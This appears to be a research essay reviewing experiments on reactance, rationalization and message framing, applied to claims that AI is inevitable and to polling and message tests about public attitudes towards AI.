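Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that both theories are right in different circumstances. They argued that people rationalize a restriction that is absolute (complete, certain and permanent) and resist one they have some chance of escaping.

In the first of two experiments, 76 undergraduates read online that experts had concluded lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third group read that the law would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they would support lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

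The second experiment, with 258 American adults, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. This time there were two uncertain versions, in which the chance that officials would vote against the ban was either "quite small" or "reasonable". Participants rated how important using a phone while driving was to them and how much it would bother them if they couldn't. The table compares each group with a control group that read nothing about a restriction. For the phone ban, it includes only the people who read about the United States.

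| Restriction | What people read | Difference from the control group | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower speed limits | Will definitely take effect | More favourable to lower limits | .04 |
| Lower speed limits | Will probably pass a vote | Less favourable to lower limits | .06 |
| Phone ban | Will definitely take effect | Valued phone use less | .02 |
| Phone ban | Very likely | Valued phone use more | .04 |
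| Phone ban | Somewhat likely | Valued phone use more | .001 |

The "very likely" result matters most for AI. Even a small chance that the ban would fail turned acceptance into resistance, and people who thought the ban very likely did not differ significantly from those who thought it only somewhat likely. If this is right, convincing an audience that a change is almost certain produces none of the acceptance that certainty would.

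Instead of defending their freedom, participants may simply have inferred that an uncontested law is a good law and a contested one is a bad law. To test this simpler explanation, Laurin and colleagues had half of the participants in the phone experiment read the same material about India, where the ban could not affect them. Among those participants, the certainty of the ban made no significant difference. This weakens the simpler explanation but does not completely rule it out, because Americans may learn less about what is sensible from Indian legislators than from their own. In the speed-limit experiment, only frequent drivers showed reactance and rationalization, which is some further evidence against the simpler explanation.

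The evidence for this pattern is thin. The speed-limit experiment had about 25 people per group, and the phone experiment had about 32. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers conventionally want it below .05. The overall pattern in the phone experiment had a p-value below .001, but four of the five comparisons in the table have p-values between .02 and .06. A cluster of values that close to the threshold is a common warning sign in small studies. For the phone ban, the paper also reports comparisons between two groups with the degrees of freedom for comparing four, so it is hard to judge exactly how strong those results are.

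The "very likely" result also seems to conflict with the tuition study, in which students who read that a large fee increase was 80% likely were more accepting of it than those who read 20%. But Kay and colleagues had no group that read no forecast, and students who read 80% might still have been more hostile than such a group. The two papers would then be compatible, because raising the possibility of an unwelcome change would make people more hostile to it, and increasing its likelihood would gradually reduce that hostility. Fees and elections also differ from bans because they do not forbid anything.

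Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, mention another theory that could explain the 2012 result. People put the most effort into a goal when it is difficult but possible, and give up when it becomes impossible. This explains why resistance would disappear once a restriction is certain, but not why people would then like the restriction more than if they had never heard of it, so some form of rationalization is still necessary.

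How much attention people pay to a restriction may matter as well as how certain it is. A follow-up study, *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), found that people endorsed restrictive policies and played down the freedom they had lost if they were distracted or had not been prompted to think about the restriction. They reacted against the policies when the researchers directed their full attention to it.

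### When the change takes effect

The restrictions in the 2012 experiments were only announcements. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared people's answers just before and just after each of three real changes took effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes the method.

The first change was a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. Laurin recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, and those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began were more positive about it than those who answered on the Tuesday before. The later group was probably not responding to evidence that the ban worked, because most people can't learn much about the effects of a bottle ban in a week. But the two groups may have differed in other ways.

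The second was an Ontario law against smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Smokers reported what share of their smoking they did in those places, and answered again later. Those who answered again after the law took effect recalled a smaller share than they had first reported. Those who answered again just before it took effect did not change their estimates. Laurin interprets this as smokers playing down how much the law affected them. The measure is ingenious but indirect, since it concerns what smokers remembered rather than what they thought of the law.

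The third was Donald Trump's first inauguration, in January 2017. Laurin surveyed Americans twice beforehand and once in the three days afterwards, having registered the design and analysis in advance to avoid choosing an analysis that flattered the results. Attitudes towards the Trump presidency improved once it began, and tended to do so even among people who had preferred another candidate or who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration. The improvement was associated with a feeling that the presidency had become real.

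This is the best evidence for rationalization in the group because the study was preregistered and used repeated surveys. Laurin concludes that polls about a planned policy will "overestimate how much opposition will actually emerge" once it takes effect. That may be true of opinion, but it doesn't follow that fewer people will act on their opposition than polls suggest. The three days after the inauguration included 21 January, when millions of Americans joined the Women's March. Average attitudes can soften slightly while a large minority organizes, and that minority may matter more to a company that wants to build a data centre.

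Support for Stockholm's road charge also rose after it came into force, although drivers had time to see its effect on traffic. Laurin's studies suggest that some of the change in opinion in cases like this comes before people have had time to learn much.

Other restrictions have met resistance after they took effect. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study of American college students, which found that underage students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. The law was in force but easy to break, so it was not absolute in Laurin and colleagues' sense. A law that people can evade may produce the same reactance as one that might not take effect.

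### Doubts about replication

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2012 experiments. Laurin's list of work on the Magic Lab's *Publications* page includes later papers on restrictive policies but no repeat of the original studies with larger samples. This is a serious gap because the distinction between "definitely" and "very likely" depends on the original experiments.

Related research on cognitive dissonance is the best available guide to how such a replication might turn out. Kay and colleagues based their prediction partly on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and often change the belief to relieve it. In a classic test, researchers ask people to write an essay for a position they oppose. They tell some people that the choice is theirs and simply instruct the others to write it. People who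 think they chose freely have no excuse for what they wrote, so they should move further towards that position than the others.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. The essay argued for higher tuition fees, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Students who had a choice about writing it did not change their attitudes significantly more than those who did not. Both groups ended up less opposed to higher fees than students who had written about a neutral topic, so arguing for the increase seemed to affect their views. The 1983 experiment on which Vaidis and colleagues based their design had 10 people per group and reported an effect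 of 2.4 standard deviations, more than five times the size of a typical effect in social psychology.

Some critics replied that the students who received an instruction still felt fairly free, which would reduce the difference between the groups. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that this may have contributed. But they point out that researchers had counted nine earlier results as support for the theory although the instructed group felt even freer in those cases. They also list about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind, none of them preregistered and most with fewer than 25 people per group.

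The failure does not refute Kay or Laurin, because the essay test concerns how people justify their own actions, whereas the rationalization studies concern events people did not choose. Sleegers and colleagues say they have not disproved dissonance theory either. But the older rationalization studies have similar weaknesses. The tuition study had about 17 students per group, and the election study had about 19 people for each combination of party and forecast. The inauguration study therefore deserves the most weight, and the sharp line between "definitely" and "very likely" is plausible but not established.

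### From laws to sales pitches

The claim that AI is coming whatever anyone does is closest to the "very likely" version of the phone ban, because listeners have reasons to doubt it even though the speaker sounds certain. The speaker often profits if people believe the claim, critics dispute it, and the heads of two leading AI companies have talked about slowing development. If the 2012 pattern holds, the claim should produce reactance in people who stand to lose something they value, such as illustrators who want to keep drawing by hand for a living, and little response in everyone else. A national poll would average these groups together and could easily miss the effect.

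Some listeners fully believe the claim, and Laurin and colleagues would expect them to rationalize. But Ron Theusch, the truck driver who said he could do nothing about self-driving trucks, sounds more like the defeated people in Brehm's theory. Laurin and colleagues allow that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent to rationalize even when they are certain. Losing one's livelihood could be one.

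The biggest gap in the inference is that these experiments tested decisions by authorities, not claims by sellers. A government can make its announcement true by passing the law, and trustees can make theirs true by raising the fees. A company's forecast depends partly on whether people buy the product, so they can resist by not buying it. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* distinguishes three reasons why people resist a message: a threat to their freedom, reluctance to change, and concern about deception. The third seems much more relevant to a sales pitch than to a speed limit. People who reject an executive's forecast because they think it is self-serving are not showing reactance. Sellers' claims could also provoke people less than laws do, since a company is safer to ignore than a government. Experiments in which people read forecasts about AI are more directly relevant.

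An AI tool that an employer has already installed is more like the bottle ban after it took effect. Laurin's field studies suggest that employees will be a little more positive about the tool in the first days than they were just before it was introduced. But many of these changes are not absolute, because the employer is only trying the tool out or staff can ignore it. An AI summary above every page of search results is harder to avoid. *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* cites several studies of compulsory information technology in which reactance was associated with negative attitudes and less willingness to comply, so making people use a tool does not reliably make them accept it.

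The only direct evidence here about AI products is Oh, Nah and Yang's survey of 297 people in *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*. People who thought the AI applications they used were more autonomous felt a greater threat to their freedom and more reactance. But they also found these applications more personalized, which cancelled out the negative effect of reactance on their attitudes. This suggests how someone could resent a product and still like it. The link between autonomy and threat was stronger among people who felt more in control. These findings are correlational, so they cannot show that autonomy causes reactance, and the survey did not ask about claims of inevitability.

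Giving people reasons for a change seems to reduce their resistance. *Vaccination policy reactance* reports that a vaccine mandate provoked less reactance when researchers explained its benefits for either public health or the economy. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment with about 500 people on smart thermostats that change their own settings, the average anger score was 1.77 without a justification and 1.49 with one. Forceful language raised reactance. These results suggest that talking about benefits doesn't always backfire, but they don't support telling people that a change is inevitable without giving them a reason to want it.

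In the 2013 follow-up, people accepted restrictions when nobody drew their attention to what they were losing. This suggests a further disadvantage of claiming that AI is inevitable. An executive who announces that resistance is pointless makes customers think about the choice they no longer have, which they would have little reason to do if the company added AI to the product without comment.

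## Experiments that vary what people read about AI

Nobody seems to have published a randomized experiment on how people respond to reading that AI is inevitable. A simple one would give two groups the same description of AI and tell only one group that AI will spread whatever anyone does. For now, the evidence on the effect of such claims is indirect. In the closest experiment, researchers told people when AI might replace workers. Several others compared responses to descriptions of AI's benefits with responses to descriptions of its risks.

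### Forecasts with a date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the closest experiment in March 2024, with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to be able to replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineer to nurse. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group received no date. Everyone then answered questions about their own jobs, other people's jobs and what the government should do.

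According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies. The only forecast that significantly raised worry about job loss by itself was the one for 2060, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). (The opening of that press release gives a different impression, that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and readers who stop there will come away with the wrong result.)

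Menon and Zhang suggest that a prediction for 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, claims that AI is inevitable are less convincing when they predict rapid change. An executive who says AI will transform every job within thirty years may worry people more than one who says it will do so within two.

These results don't fit either reactance or rationalization particularly well. Reactance should have increased support for limits on automation, since they are the obvious way to resist losing your job to a machine, but support did not increase. Rationalization should have made job losses seem less bad, but people worried more. However, worry is a poor test of rationalization, because it depends on how likely people think an event is as well as how much they would mind it. Someone who has just learned that job losses are more likely than they thought could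 mind each one less and still worry more.

The forecasts also hardly changed what people expected, unlike those in the Stanford tuition experiment. Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn", even when the forecast is for only a few years ahead. People who don't believe a forecast have no reason to resign themselves to it or rebel against it.

These forecasts also differ from inevitability claims in purpose, since nobody told the participants that they had no say or that they should welcome AI because it was coming. The experiment took place in early 2024, when many people would have found a forecast of transformative AI by 2026 easier to dismiss than they would today.

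### An imaginary politician

The largest experiment comes closer to how promoters of AI talk. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 read no speech. The others read one of three short speeches by an imaginary politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

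In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity, new jobs and more time for creative work, mentioned no risks, and promised that "misplaced fears" would not stop technological progress. This speech was both one-sided and dismissive of objections. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain, gave both sets of predictions and promised both kinds of policy. None of the speeches claimed that AI was inevitable, because promising that fears will not stop progress implies that they could.

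Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The optimistic speech lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic speech raised it by 6.7 points, and the balanced speech raised it by 4.0 points. The speeches had larger effects on the reasons people gave. The share who gave a pro-market argument rose by 8.3 points after the optimistic speech, and the share who mentioned job losses rose by 12.1 points after the pessimistic speech. Some of these people were probably repeating what they had just read.

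The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among participants who, before reading anything, had written pessimistic answers about what AI and automation were doing to jobs. If a politician insults fearful people by calling their fears "misplaced", these participants should have wanted more intervention. The result is evidence against the idea that dismissing concerns always backfires, although the dismissal was two words in an otherwise friendly speech. Battiston and colleagues also did not test a speech that promised jobs without dismissing fears, so the promise may have caused the whole reduction, and the dismissal may have slightly weakened it.

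The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention by 5.7 points in the United States and 2.4 points in Germany, and raised it by 0.4 points in Italy. Only the American figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, although Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences between the countries. Yet when people chose from a list of policies, those who had read any of the speeches, including the optimistic one, were slightly more likely to support redistribution and constraints on big technology companies. Perhaps reading anything about the subject prompts people to select more policies.

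### Petitions

Most framing experiments measure only opinions. Battiston and colleagues also asked whether participants would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. Among people who had read no speech, 45% said they would sign one.

The optimistic speech reduced that share by 3.0 points, mainly because fewer people chose the pessimistic petition. It did not lead more people to choose the optimistic one. The balanced speech reduced willingness to sign by 3.5 points, mainly because fewer people chose the optimistic petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but this conclusion is too broad, because the pessimistic speech had no significant effect.

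Among the 2,194 participants with negative feelings towards technology, the share unwilling to sign anything rose by 6.4 percentage points after the optimistic speech. These participants were the most likely to show reactance, yet on average they became less willing to act. This result would disappoint a company that wants supporters but fairly please one that only wants to be left alone, since the speech discouraged some opponents without provoking the rest.

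A message can also mobilize one group even if it has little effect on average. Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech increased willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. Battiston and colleagues looked at many groups, so some differences will have arisen by chance, but this one is unlikely to be one of them because it is about four times its standard error. The result is surprising because young adults have soured most on AI in American polls.

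Across the whole experiment, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not link signatures on the website to the speeches, so the experiment shows how the speeches affected people's intentions but not their actions.

About two months later, 2,991 participants answered a second survey, and the speeches no longer had a detectable effect on their policy views. With roughly 750 people per group, the follow-up was probably large enough to detect the pessimistic speech's effect if it had lasted in full. It was too small to detect the optimistic speech's 2.6-point effect, which may or may not have lasted.

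### Good news and bad news

Positive messages can improve opinions of AI, but not by much. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports the oldest experiment here, run in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The researchers gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. One group also read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" sentence). A second group read that AI "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" sentence). A third read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. Everyone then rated their support for developing AI, funding it and not banning it. The researchers combined these ratings into a scale from 0 to 4.

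Average support was 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.55 after both, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence. The gap between the highest and lowest averages was statistically significant but small, at 0.17 standard deviations. The experiment therefore shows that people support AI slightly more after reading praise of it than after reading that it may kill everyone, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that positive framing works. Support after either sentence alone did not differ significantly from support after neither. The progress sentence raised support by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with no sentence, and the experiment was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

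Pictures made no difference by themselves, but they did when combined with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the progress sentence with images of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the Pandora's box sentence with killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

Bingaman and colleagues thought that longer messages might have stronger effects, and a later experiment supports this idea. In May 2024, researchers gave some American adults a mock news article of about 400 words. One version, read by 829 people, was titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All" and promised better diagnoses, safer streets and personal tuition. The other version, read by 877 people, covered the same topics negatively. Another 1,330 people read only a definition of AI. All three groups rated the likely impact of AI on jobs, health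 care, public safety, education and quality of life, on scales from 1 to 7.

The positive article raised these ratings by an average of 0.40 points, and the negative one lowered them by 0.80. The positive article also increased support for developing AI by 0.24 points, while the negative one reduced it by 0.67. (The published figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks are identical to those for support, so one pair may be a copying error.) This is the best evidence that a one-sided positive message works, because the comparison is with people who read no argument. However, the groups may not have been perfectly comparable, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article and could not apply that rule to people who had no article to read.

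The positive article did not reduce support for federal regulation. The negative article increased it by 0.21 points and made people more inclined to say that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI. A company can apparently improve people's opinion of AI without reducing their support for regulation.

In both of the larger text experiments, bad news changed people's responses two to three times as much as good news did. The same pattern appears among managers, who decide whether others will use AI. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed videos about AI to some of 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. A video about job losses reduced managers' intention to adopt AI and to argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. A video about productivity had no significant effect on average.

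It isn't clear why bad news about AI has a stronger effect than good news. People may give more weight to losses than to gains. If so, promoters need to reach the public several times as often as critics do, which a large company can afford. Or people may already know the benefits from advertisements but learn something new from a detailed account of the harms. In that case, promoters could do better by finding a benefit that people haven't heard about.

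Comparing AI with humans can make people less worried about it, as listing its benefits can. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in several European countries. Participants who first considered whether human recruiters might discriminate were less concerned about discrimination by AI. Those who first considered AI became more concerned about human recruiters. A promoter could exploit this by comparing AI with the flawed people it would replace. Unlike a list of benefits, that comparison addresses a non-technical concern. The objection is about fairness, and it is reasonable to reply by asking whether people would be fairer.

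Some opponents may not be persuaded by any such argument. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose the use of AI, but most of those who did said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. An optimistic speech did sway pessimists in the three-country experiment, but pessimism about jobs is a prediction, which new information can change more easily than a moral view that AI is wrong. People are also unreliable judges of what would change their minds, but if the moral opponents are right about themselves, a positive message will mostly win over people who were never going to protest.

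### Style and substance

Critics of the AI industry often object to language that describes AI as if it were a person, because they think it exaggerates what AI can do. This objection is related to the one about inevitability, because a sentence such as "AI is transforming the workplace" leaves out the people who decided to transform it.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording matters. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven or eight pages of news and explanatory text about either large language models, which power chatbots, or the systems that recommend films and products. Each packet had two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version described recommendation systems as "smart engines" that predicted what people might want, while the other described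 them as sets of algorithms that companies used to make predictions. Participants answered questions before and after reading. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 718 participants in four groups, one for each topic and version.

The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, because they can provide evidence for or against an effect. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The 12 included who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, and whether AI is good for society. An effect could still exist but be too small for a study of this size to find.

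Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterward, they viewed AI's impact on society more negatively, and the evidence for that change was overwhelming (a Bayes factor of about 147,000). They also had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on who is responsible for harm from AI and whether it will replace human workers hardly changed.

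This part of the study is weaker than the rest because Hou and colleagues compared these 97 people's answers with their own answers from before the reading, not with those of a group that read something else. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, which may explain some of the change in those answers. The question about AI's impact on society was the same both times, so that result is more trustworthy. It suggests that executives who warn of catastrophe are probably not making people fonder of AI, though critics call such warnings marketing.

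### Showing people who is in charge

Explaining what people do in developing and using AI may affect readers more than whether a sentence mentions those people. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide from the FrameWorks Institute, which Nat Kendall-Taylor runs, recommends describing human involvement at every stage of AI, from choosing and cleaning the data to designing and testing the program, interpreting the results and deciding what to use them for. This comes close to directly answering technological determinism, because a process that depends on so many people's choices could have gone differently.

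Of the 8,255 people in the research behind the guide, 7,867 were American adults who took part in survey experiments. The FrameWorks Institute ran three of these experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, according to its methods supplement. Participants had to keep a short message on the screen for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, except for a control group that went straight to the questions. The institute also interviewed 100 people and held six group discussions with six people each.

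In the survey experiments, people who read about human involvement were less likely to think that AI can function without humans. The FrameWorks Institute calls the reduction significant, but its recommendation doesn't give the size. In the discussions and interviews, people began to see AI as something humans can control, but mostly after reading a different message. It described AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and has no awareness or consciousness. Some who had said that AI might one day "take over" then seemed reassured.

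Group discussions with 36 people and interviews with 100 can show that this change of view happens, but not how often. No one measured whether the participants became less willing to believe that AI is inevitable. The wording experiment is another reason for caution. Hou and colleagues consistently described companies as using the systems in one version of the recommendation packet, but its readers were no less worried about humans losing control of AI than readers of the other version. The two results are compatible, since changing the grammar is much subtler than explaining who does what, but together they suggest that the explanation has to be explicit.

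The guide is also advocacy. The FrameWorks Institute wrote it for people who want AI regulated in the public interest, and chose messages partly for their ability to increase support for policies against harm. This affects which results the institute looked for, but it doesn't make the experiments wrong. Like the rhetoric it opposes, the guide also relies on the deficit model. It attributes the fear that AI will take over to a misconception about what AI is, and recommends a definition partly because it pushes that fear into the background. But the heads of leading AI companies, who know what AI is, express the same fear.

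The table sets out the main designs and results. A "point" in the results for the speeches is a percentage point.

| Experiment | Participants | What they read or watched | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UC Merced: dated forecasts, March 2024 | 2,440 US adults | Transformative AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or no date | More concern about unemployment when the forecasts are combined; no change in policy views |
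| Battiston and colleagues: speeches, October–November 2024 | 11,418 adults in the US, Germany and Italy | Optimistic, pessimistic or balanced speech, or none | Demand for intervention: −2.6, +6.7 and +4.0 points. Willingness to sign a petition: −3.0, no significant change and −3.5 points |
| Bingaman and colleagues: single sentences, March 2020 | 1,936 US adults | "Social progress", "Pandora's box", both or neither | Progress above Pandora's box by 0.17 standard deviations; neither differed significantly from no sentence |
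| Mock news articles, May 2024 | 3,036 US adults | Benefits, risks or only a definition | Expected impact of AI on a seven-point scale: +0.40 for benefits, −0.80 for risks |
| Merritt and colleagues: videos | 2,000 managers in the US and UK | Productivity or job losses | Intended adoption and advocacy: no significant change for productivity; −0.4 to −0.5 standard deviations for job losses |
| Hou and colleagues: wording, January–May 2026 | 718 US adults, plus 97 in the "Doomsday" group | Human-like or neutral descriptions; articles on catastrophic risk | No meaningful effect of wording; more negative view of AI's impact after "Doomsday" |
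| FrameWorks Institute: explanations, July 2022–March 2023 | 7,867 US adults | Short messages about what AI is and who makes it, or none | Less belief that AI works without humans |

In these experiments, one-sided praise of AI usually improved people's views of it slightly or had no effect. None found that praise made people's overall opinion of AI worse than no message did. This weighs against critics' claim that such messages turn the public against AI. But the finding applies to attitudes and, to a lesser extent, petitions. The results above don't cover whether people later used AI more or whether they trusted the person who praised it.

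### One reading and years of repetition

An experiment of this kind measures the effect of one more message on people who have already heard a great many. The control group in May 2024 had lived through 18 months of publicity about ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what people would think if nobody had promoted AI. If promotion had already persuaded or alienated everyone it could, one more article would change very little, and researchers could easily conclude that promotion doesn't matter when it had mattered enormously.

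Repeated messages could also affect people differently from a single one, and an experiment with one reading can't show how. Small effects might add up, as Hou and colleagues point out about their null result. They might fade between messages, as the effects of the speeches seem to have done within two months. Or a claim that people find mildly interesting the first time might irritate them after many repetitions, particularly if the promised benefits haven't arrived.

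Surveys that question the same people more than once provide some evidence of whether news changes opinions about AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans' use of technology news predicted how their support for AI changed over time. But people choose their own news, and those who are growing more supportive of AI have more reason to read about it, so the change in opinion may have caused the news use as much as resulted from it.

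Timing matters too. *What does the public think about AI*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, warns that results in this field depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they ask and when. Bingaman and colleagues asked about AI when the familiar examples were Alexa and Siri. The FrameWorks surveys began before ChatGPT's release and ended after it. People may have found a sentence about AI solving the world's problems far-fetched in 2020 and taken it as marketing in 2026.

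Participants are also far more attentive than ordinary listeners. Battiston and colleagues did not let people continue until they had understood the speech, and Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 and tested them on the text. Outside an experiment, people who dislike an executive's message can scroll past it or go straight to somebody who disagrees. This attentiveness probably increases the effects in these experiments, although it could also make readers more critical.

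The most serious gap in these experiments is that none of them used a speaker whom participants would recognize. Bingaman and colleagues attributed their claims to "some", the mock articles looked like news, and Battiston and colleagues invented a politician so that nobody would mistake the speech for a real leader's. These choices help isolate the effect of the words, but the public hears these arguments from people it recognizes and, in the United States at least, mostly distrusts. Listeners who think a speaker stands to gain from a claim have a reason to discount it that no participant had when reading about "misplaced fears".

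Researchers can test whether people resist a message or its speaker by varying the two separately. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomizing whether people read good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment and which source it came from. To test the inevitability claim, researchers could show two groups the same sentence saying that AI is coming whatever anyone does, attributed for one group to a scientist with no financial interest in AI and for the other to the chief executive of an AI company. If only the second group resisted, they would be reacting to the speaker, and better arguments would not change that.

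## Message tests by pollsters and campaigns

Campaigns, trade groups and advocacy organizations often test the slogans and speakers that the public actually hears. Academic experimenters have mostly avoided these, but the sponsors of the message tests usually want one side to win.

### How a message test works

The simplest test is to show people a statement and ask whether they agree with it, trust it or find it convincing. In a forced choice, people pick which of two statements, often lines that rival politicians might use, is closer to their view. In a dial test, members of a small group listen to a script and turn dials to show how they feel about each part. Randomized exposure, which the framing experiments also used, is the most informative method, because it compares people who saw a message with people who did not.

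Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, runs randomized tests. The firm "tests real-world messages and ads in survey experiments", according to *Republicans Unpopular 2025 Plan Leaves Them Vulnerable in 2026* (2025), a memo from the DCCC, the party's House campaign committee. For *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026), the firm tested 21 messages on 5,474 people in four days and measured how well they moved voters towards a Democratic candidate.

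Ratings are cheaper to collect but harder to interpret, because people can find an argument convincing and still reject its conclusion. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey in which 1,202 American adults read arguments for and against regulating AI systems that make important decisions about people. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation. But 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing, and 79% finally supported a compulsory government test for such systems. A trade group opposed to regulation could therefore truthfully say that most Americans find its arguments convincing, even though a large majority supports the test.

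Message ratings have some value. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of .41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude. However, people who already agree with a message may rate it highly, which would produce a correlation without any persuasion.

Asking people directly whether a message changed their view is unreliable. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, showed that people often answer such questions by reporting the view they hold rather than any change in it. For example, someone who never liked a candidate will say that a scandal made them less likely to vote for that candidate. A later correction notice, *Errata*, fixed four errors but kept the finding that answers to such questions often misstate even the direction of an effect.

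### Do people trust the promise?

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 set of slides from Blue Rose Research, reports that 36% of the 2,716 people asked on 10 March trusted the statement "AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone" and 56% distrusted it. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported the resulting net trust rating of −20. A claim that AI "will not cause widespread job losses" had a much lower net rating of −41, with 26% trusting it and 67% distrusting it.

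Gizmodo did not mention that Blue Rose asked how much people trusted each statement when "leaders in government and the technology industry" made it. The ratings therefore combine doubt about the claim with distrust of the speakers.

The gap between the two ratings is easier to interpret because the speakers and answer options were the same. People responded worse to the denial of a concern about jobs than to the promise of a benefit. This would make sense if they were mostly judging the claims, since the denial contradicts what most of them already believe. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. The promise of productivity is also an unusually strong claim, because anyone who expects AI to enrich only some people has to reject the word "everyone".

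Neither rating shows that the statements turned people against AI, because Blue Rose did not report what people thought before hearing them or compare those people with others who heard no statement.

### ITIF's objections

ITIF, the think tank that called the survey a Democratic messaging document, is right about the survey's purpose. Blue Rose reports that in experiments with more than a thousand videos, populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. But a campaign that wants to win also needs accurate numbers, so the survey's purpose is a better reason to suspect Blue Rose's choice of what to publish than to disbelieve every figure.

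ITIF's criticism is strongest against the forced choices. Blue Rose asked whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or helping those companies outcompete the world, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents favored helping workers by 58% to 20%. Only the second option was described as harming workers, so the result is hardly surprising. ITIF adds that the question presents the two goals as conflicting, whereas productivity has raised living standards over time. In another forced choice, 55% wanted companies to be financially responsible for the jobs AI eliminates and 24% wanted them free to profit as the market allows. That question was loaded too, since the first option also ruled out "unlimited profits".

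ITIF's complaint about priming is much weaker. ITIF says Blue Rose used the idea of an economy "rigged for the elite" to influence people before measuring their views. That idea comes first in the slides, but Blue Rose asked about it in a separate survey in December 2025, three months before the trust questions, and offered "mostly fair for everyone" as the alternative. Blue Rose did not publish its full March questionnaire with the slides, so readers cannot rule out that another question influenced the answers.

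ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying a balanced result beneath an alarming one, but both organizations emphasized the numbers that suited them. The balanced result was that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. The alarming one was that 69% thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both are on the same slide, along with a result ITIF does not mention, that 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic.

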